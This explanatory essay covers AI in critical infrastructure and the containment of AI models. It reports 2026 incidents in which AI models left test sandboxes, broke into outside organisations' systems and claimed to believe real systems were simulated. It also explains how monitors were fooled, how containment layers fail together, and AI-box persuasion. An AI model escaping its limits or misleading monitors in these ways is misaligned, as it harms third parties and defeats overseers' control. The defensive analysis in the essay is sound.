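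Triton, discovered in 2017, was malware for the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. If the attackers had disabled that system, they could have pushed the plant into a dangerous state. However, a mistake in their code made the safety controllers detect a fault and shut the plant down, which led to the discovery. A safety system isn't an independent barrier if someone can reprogram it over the network, as the attackers could here. The controllers had a physical key that could block reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes. NIST now recommends keeping such keys in the "Run" position except during programming.

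The best-documented recent case is an attack on a Polish heat and power plant on 29 December 2025. CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, spent more than three months on the case and describes it in *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The attackers first broke into a wind farm, and from there got into a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with power sites. A wrong setting let any device on that network connect to any other, and the attackers found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password.

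After exploring the plant's systems for a week, the attackers stopped several controllers and set passwords so that staff couldn't restart them. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded the programs from backups, starting while the attackers were still in the network. None of the 50,000 residents who depend on the plant lost heat.

Contractors were working at the plant that day, so its owner first assumed that one of them had made a mistake. CERT Polska investigated mainly because it knew of similar events elsewhere. The reset also erased the controllers' logs, so operators need to keep copies elsewhere if they want to know what happened.

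The same day, attackers damaged equipment at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. Local equipment could keep running without instructions from the centre, which is useful for any plant that an AI might control remotely.

### What an AI operator adds

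An AI operator has access to the controls and knowledge of the process. Most attackers have lacked that knowledge, but an AI that turned hostile, or an attacker who took control of the AI, would start with it.

False inputs can also make an honest AI do harm. If a sensor reports that a hall is cold when it is hot, the AI may reduce the cooling. Someone can also deceive an AI that reads text through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document such as a maintenance note. A human operator can be fooled too, but may walk into the hall and notice the heat.

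Attackers can also reach infrastructure through the software around the AI. An agent framework is the program that passes a model's decisions to its tools, so it usually holds the credentials for whatever the model may control. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google counted more than 1,500 AI-related vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, including 782 in agent frameworks. Attackers have exploited only a handful of the 1,500. Still, an attacker who takes over a framework can send commands as if they came from the model, without manipulating the model itself. The hijacked Python package for Microsoft's Agent Framework shows that attackers already target these programs.

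If AI takes over much of the work, staff may also forget how to run the plant by hand, a skill Ukraine relied on to restore power after the 2015 cyberattack on its grid. Few organisations are confident they could do it even now. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that in a survey of nearly 700 professionals, only 15% said their organisation could fully sustain critical operations by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% didn't know.

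WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes an intrusion at a Mexican water utility in which the attackers used Claude and GPT models. Claude identified a system connected to the water equipment, apparently without being asked. The attempt to reach that equipment failed, and Dragos found no new attack methods. The case is better evidence that AI speeds up intrusions than that it can supply the engineering knowledge to wreck a plant.

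### The joint guidance

In December 2025, CISA issued voluntary guidance on AI for infrastructure owners, written with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It asks owners to understand the risks of AI, test and govern it, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. It also asks them to consider whether they need AI, and to check first whether an established technology would do the job.

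The firmest advice concerns language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can invent plausible but false information. For other AI, the guidance recommends that:

- the plant sends data out to the AI, and the AI has no standing connection into the plant;
- a person takes part in important decisions;
- the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI's output crosses set limits;
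- suppliers reveal any AI in their products and let the owner turn it off;
- staff practise checking the AI against other evidence, including their own senses.

The first recommendation largely restricts an AI outside the plant to giving advice. The AI receives data but can't send commands, so a person has to carry out its suggestions. Google's cooling system, by contrast, needs a connection that carries commands from the AI back to the equipment.

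Human approval provides less protection than it seems to. An operator who sees false readings may approve a harmful command, and one who has accepted 500 good suggestions may not check the next. As with code review, an owner can test how carefully staff check suggestions by inserting a few that are harmless but clearly wrong. If staff accept nearly all of them, the AI is in practice controlling the plant directly, and according to the guidance, a problem can then escalate before anyone notices.

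The guidance leaves the design of failsafes to each industry. It doesn't say which limits should work without software, although that is the most important design decision for a plant under hostile control.

### A cooling plant under hostile control

Consider a data centre whose servers give off 10 megawatts of heat. Pumps circulate 100 cubic metres of cold water between the server halls and the chillers, which use compressors to cool it. Suppose an attacker or a hostile AI has complete control of the plant's controllers and the operators' screens.

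A relief valve is a spring-loaded valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. An interlock is a safety device that prevents a dangerous physical state whatever the control software commands. A hard-wired interlock has no software. For example, a pressure switch in a pump's power supply can cut off the motor directly. In manual operation, staff use switches and valves that bypass the controllers.

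| Hostile command | Relief valve | Hard-wired interlock | Manual operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the pumps against closed valves | stops the damage if it can pass the pumps' full flow | yes, a pressure switch | usually too slow |
| Shut a valve suddenly in a long pipe | may open too late | no | too slow |
| Let liquid refrigerant into a compressor | no | yes, a liquid-level switch | usually too slow |
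| Restart a compressor again and again | no | yes, a timer that enforces a pause | perhaps |
| Stop all the chillers | no | saves the servers by turning them off | yes, if staff are quick |
| Run machines slightly too hard for months | no | no | only if someone notices |
| Lock staff out of the controllers | no | no | yes |

The second row needs a different remedy. Suddenly stopping water in a pipe creates a pressure surge:

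surge = density of water × speed of the pressure wave × speed of the water

Suddenly closing a valve on water moving at 2 metres per second in a steel pipe raises the pressure by the water's density times the speed of the pressure wave times the change in velocity. This is roughly 1,000 × 1,200 × 2 = 2.4 million pascals, about 24 times atmospheric pressure. The simplest protection is a gearbox that physically prevents the valve from closing quickly.

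If the chillers stop but the pumps keep running, the water absorbs the servers' heat. Each kilogram takes about 4.19 kilojoules to warm by one degree, so the time for the water to warm by 10 degrees is:

100,000 kg × 4.19 × 10 ÷ 10,000 kilowatts ≈ 420 seconds

Staff would have about seven minutes to restart the chillers by hand. If false readings hid the problem for the first five minutes, staff would have only two left. A tank with another 500 cubic metres of cold water would extend the seven minutes to about 42, as long as the pumps kept running. An independent thermometer with its own alarm would let staff use all of that time.

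A one-way data link has a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so readings can leave but no command can come back. It is meant to prevent anyone from seizing the controllers over the link, and it would stop none of the commands in the table once someone had seized them. It doesn't protect against a contractor's infected laptop or a forgotten second connection, such as the mobile network in Poland.

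An AI with direct control needs to send commands, but the channel can be very narrow. A small device could accept a single number from it, the target water temperature, and reject anything outside 16 to 22 degrees or any change of more than one degree in ten minutes. The AI could still save energy, but it couldn't send most of the commands in the table. Such a device needs very little code, so its maker could realistically prove that code correct. The ordinary controllers would still need interlocks in case an attacker got into them some other way.

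Slow wear is the hardest of these problems, because each command is within the limits. Staff may notice the wear if they use a system that the AI can't alter to compare the machines' energy use and vibration with past records.

Technicians sometimes bypass an interlock during repairs and forget to reconnect it, so the owner should test each interlock regularly by creating the condition it is meant to catch.

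Even when interlocks work, they often prevent damage by causing an outage. If the chillers stop, a temperature switch can save the servers by cutting their power, but an attacker who wanted the data centre offline has still succeeded. For some infrastructure, no state is safe for everyone. Opening a breaker protects a power line but cuts off its customers, and stopping a town's water pumps also stops the supply to its fire hydrants. A hard-wired device can't check whether such a command is justified. Operators can still limit how much any one system can switch off, for example by giving an AI control of only a few substations and requiring a person at another site to approve anything larger.

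## Judging whether software will hold an AI

Before relying on a software boundary, a developer has to judge whether it would hold the particular AI inside it. In 2026, three organisations that test advanced models found they had misjudged this.

### The incidents of 2026

- **OpenAI, July.** Models in a security test got into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, through previously unknown flaws, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).
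- **OpenAI, September.** A model in training reached the live internet because of a network misconfiguration, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.
- **Anthropic, from January.** Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations in four incidents after a misconfiguration left test environments online, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a later assessment by Anthropic.
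- **UK AI Security Institute (AISI), July.** Agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs, using internet access that the testers had allowed on purpose, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

A misconfiguration is a setting that differs from what the owner intended. The owner can find it before a run by comparing the settings with a written list and trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox. These checks don't catch an unknown flaw, because the software that contains it is set up as intended. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before July, but the sandbox could reach a package service with flaws nobody knew about. The owner therefore also needs protections that still work after one has failed.

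AISI's testers wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do. They had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and AISI says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Only the July incident at OpenAI shows a tested boundary failing against a model that attacked it. In Anthropic's incidents the way out was already open, so they show that a model may use such an opening, but not whether a sealed sandbox would have held Claude. Anthropic first said its models had believed the real systems were part of a simulation. It later concluded that they had disregarded considerable evidence that the systems were real, and that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

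Early signs also went unnoticed or didn't reach the right people. Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August. At OpenAI, one team saw an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related problem on 5 July didn't know how far the activity went. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own security alert.

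### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a developer has a model try to leave its sandbox 300 times, and it fails every time. If the true chance of escape were 1% per run, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If an AI escaped in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no escapes in a test of 300 runs would be just under 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a test with that result therefore rules out only escape rates above about 1%. A company that then did a million runs could have up to about 10,000 escapes without contradicting its test. As a rule of thumb, the highest escape rate consistent with a test that had no escapes is 3 divided by the number of runs. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without an escape.

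A short test could easily miss a rare failure. In its first review, Anthropic checked 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. At that rate, about one in 23,500, a test of 300 runs would have had a 1.3% chance of including one. The six runs came from only three evaluations, so the risk depended heavily on the environment, and more runs of a well-configured evaluation would not have revealed the risk in a badly configured one.

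The rate also depends on the model. AISI's 122 runs used seven models. Mythos 5 overstepped its limits in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, while the other five models never did in 44 runs. Someone who tested only those five could have concluded that the rate was below about 7%, but for Mythos 5 it was 21%. The internet was open in these runs, so the figures measure what the models tried to do. Escape test results also depend on the model, and a boundary that held one model 300 times may quickly fail with a more capable one.

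Tests also cover only the situations someone thought to set up. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of its incidents, because none had combined conflicting evidence about whether the setting was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution. A hostile model that recognised a test could choose not to escape during it.

*Cyber Hard Problems* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, finds that few security metrics are reliable, repeatable and predictive of how a system will perform. It contrasts this with rope, whose strength engineers can calculate and then test directly. Testing a system without seeing inside it can miss vulnerabilities, while hiring experts to attack it is expensive and covers only part of it. Buyers often have to rely on the maker's word that it followed good procedures. A number such as "300 clean runs" is therefore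 most useful alongside knowledge of the code, and is a poor substitute for it.

### When layers fail together

Developers usually respond to this uncertainty by adding layers. Suppose an AI has to get past a sandbox, a network filter and a monitor that can stop it, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million runs:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

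Now suppose all three depend on one administrator account, and that an AI can take over this account in 0.1% of runs. The chance that everything fails becomes:

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001

This is about once in a thousand runs. A fourth layer that used the same account would barely change that rate, while making the account twice as secure would halve it. The National Academies warn that such connections are often hidden, for example when several products share a component deep in the supply chain.

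Layers can also fail together because an AI is capable enough to get past all of them. Suppose 99 out of 100 models can't get past any of the three layers and the hundredth can get past them all. Each layer still fails against 1% of models, but all three also fail together against 1%, which is 10,000 times the rate found by multiplying their separate failure rates. Tests on only the 99 weaker models wouldn't reveal this, because every layer would hold.

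Monitors can make the same mistake as the model they watch. When Anthropic tested new monitors on records of its incidents, one type would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that its environment was simulated. Another type, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. It is safer to give a monitor evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as network logs.

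### What the developers changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had been largely relying on a "single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It has since moved its riskiest internal security tests to stronger isolation and added a classifier that blocks an apparent escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. Organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to:

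- block internet access by default, and check this before every evaluation;
- let the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox first, under close supervision and without internet access;
- state clearly what the model may and may not touch;
- confirm that each task has a solution;
- watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works.

OpenAI's experience supports checking that tasks have a solution. The July test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Agents that can't succeed by the permitted route tend to look for another way.

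AISI now requires a reason for giving a test internet access, which used to be the default in this kind of exercise. It is also adding monitoring that can block actions during a test.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) commits the company to training its most advanced models without live internet access. Sandboxes run inside virtual machines, and a further barrier cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also monitors far more of its models' activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

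OpenAI replayed the July incident through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This was an easy test, since OpenAI had used that incident to improve its monitoring. A fairer test came in September, when the system flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

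Monitoring improved faster than containment. The September failure came two months after OpenAI began hardening its systems. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company's own models, when told to attack the strengthened boundaries, still found ways across some of them.

### What a safety case should contain

No single test establishes whether software will hold an AI, so a developer needs to write down the whole argument for others to challenge. Makers of other dangerous systems call this a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal to use safety cases for advanced AI, both while companies develop a model and when they release it.

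The context matters because a sandbox that is adequate for one model and task may be inadequate for the next. Here is what a case for a sandboxed coding agent might include:

| Part | What to write down | When to reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | the agent can't send data anywhere except the company's code store | the agent gets a new tool or task |
| Adversary | the model's measured skill at finding and exploiting flaws, the number of copies and the time they have | a stronger model or more copies |
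| Trusted code | every component and service the agent can reach, with versions | any update |
| Evidence | proofs and their assumptions, searches for flaws, and the failure rate that the clean runs still allow | a new flaw in any listed part |
| Shared weaknesses | accounts, hardware and people that more than one layer depends on | a change of staff or supplier |
| Response | who can stop the work, and how long it took in the last drill | a late or missed alert |

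OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The proposal covers technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, its recommendations include using versions of the model in training to attack the sandbox and every service the model could touch, and keeping records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter.

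IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

These rules would probably have helped in July, when warnings didn't reach the people who could act on them. But they cover only this type of training, not the use of the finished model, and all the named reviewers are company managers. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI companies can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. An outside reviewer with access to the evidence and no stake in the launch date would make the case more credible.

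In December, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time before a model passes an agreed capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the limits partly on how well a model predicts text, a score that OpenAI's chief scientist admits is hard to compare between companies. A model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws is a more direct measure of whether software will hold it.

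### A scale of adversaries

A safety case also has to state how strong an attacker the boundary should withstand. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* offers a scale of five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should probably stop:

| Level | Attackers | Rough effort behind one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | one person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | professionals looking for easy targets | one person, several weeks, $10,000 |
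| SL3 | criminal groups and insiders | 10 people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | leading state agencies in ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | the same agencies in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND designed the scale for people trying to steal a model, so it fits a confined AI only loosely, because the AI starts inside the boundary but can't touch the hardware. AI also lets attackers do more with the budgets in the last column, as the cheap searches of FFmpeg showed, so a developer can't assume that only a rich attacker will have new exploits. For containment, the scale is most useful for making a vague claim such as "state-of-the-art security" specific enough to test.

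### Could any boundary hold a much more capable AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, think no software boundary would reliably hold an AI far more capable than people. Their argument rests partly on ordinary bugs, but Yudkowsky also argues that such an AI could use effects its keepers don't understand. He compares the keepers to a medieval engineer who sees the plans for an air conditioner but wouldn't know why the air comes out cold.

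The people guarding a confined AI are a weakness too. In informal experiments that began in 2002, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and used only text to try to persuade a volunteer to let him out. He reports succeeding in three of five attempts, but he has kept the conversations secret, so nobody can check how he did it. In 2012, Yampolskiy published a confinement design that he hoped might delay harm from such an AI.

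*Security Mindset* is an essay by someone who has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000 and is pessimistic about software security. It estimates that very few substantial programs could go a year without a payout if their makers offered a million dollars for flaws. Its author looked for ways to make whole classes of web vulnerability impossible and found practical ones for only about 80%.

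Most of that experience is with large programs that change all the time. If a kernel is small and has been proved correct, pessimists have to point to what the proof leaves out, such as the processor, the people and the messages the AI may send. Those gaps are real, though limiting the AI to a few fixed answers would leave it little room to persuade anyone.

The 2026 incidents don't settle this question, because the models used familiar kinds of weaknesses and weren't far beyond human experts. A small, proved boundary that held several generations of models, even as they got much better at breaking everything else, would count against the pessimists. If a model got out through an effect that no threat model had listed, that would be strong evidence for them. But the decisive test would require building the AI in question, which Yudkowsky and Soares argue nobody should do.

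### Are layers enough for a limited AI?

AI companies mostly act on the more modest view that several narrow barriers can contain a model of limited ability. A coding agent needs few channels to the outside, and if it can't find new flaws in the software it runs on, ordinary isolation may be enough. Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. OpenAI had monitors that could have caught the July agents more than a day before they reached Hugging Face, but it wasn't running them on that test.

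This is a reasonable reading of both cases, but it assumes that a developer knows how limited the model is. AISI's experience suggests that such knowledge goes out of date quickly. As with Firefox, the most informative evidence would come from having successive models search the same boundary. This reading would gain support if each model found fewer serious flaws than the last. If a model escaped past several working layers and only an outsider noticed, that would be much more worrying than another wrong setting.

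### Could AI make security much easier?

In Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, Buck Shlegeris argues that discussions of security often overlook how much help AI could give. He has in mind precautions that are too tedious or expensive for people:

- An AI reads every command that staff enter and blocks those that look dangerous.
- An AI does the jobs that need powerful access, so that staff only make requests in plain English and no longer hold that access themselves.
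- An AI writes very detailed permissions for each program, which people seldom have the patience to do.
- An AI investigates every suspicious event.

Shlegeris mainly discusses human insiders, but says the same measures could restrict an AI that its developer doesn't trust. He sets aside the possibility that the guarding AI is hostile, and says he is "very unsure" whether the measures would greatly reduce the overall risk.

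OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. Its 15-minute alert in September is an early sign that this can help. But a monitor treated Mythos 5's statements about its surroundings as true, and some of Anthropic's human reviewers dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. Cheap monitoring is of limited use if it produces more alerts than people can judge well.

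A blind trial would test Shlegeris's idea directly. Skilled people and strong models would attack an organisation protected this way, without telling its defenders when, and an independent evaluator would count the missed attacks and false alarms. It would be a bad sign if the share of missed attacks grew each time the attacking and guarding models both improved.
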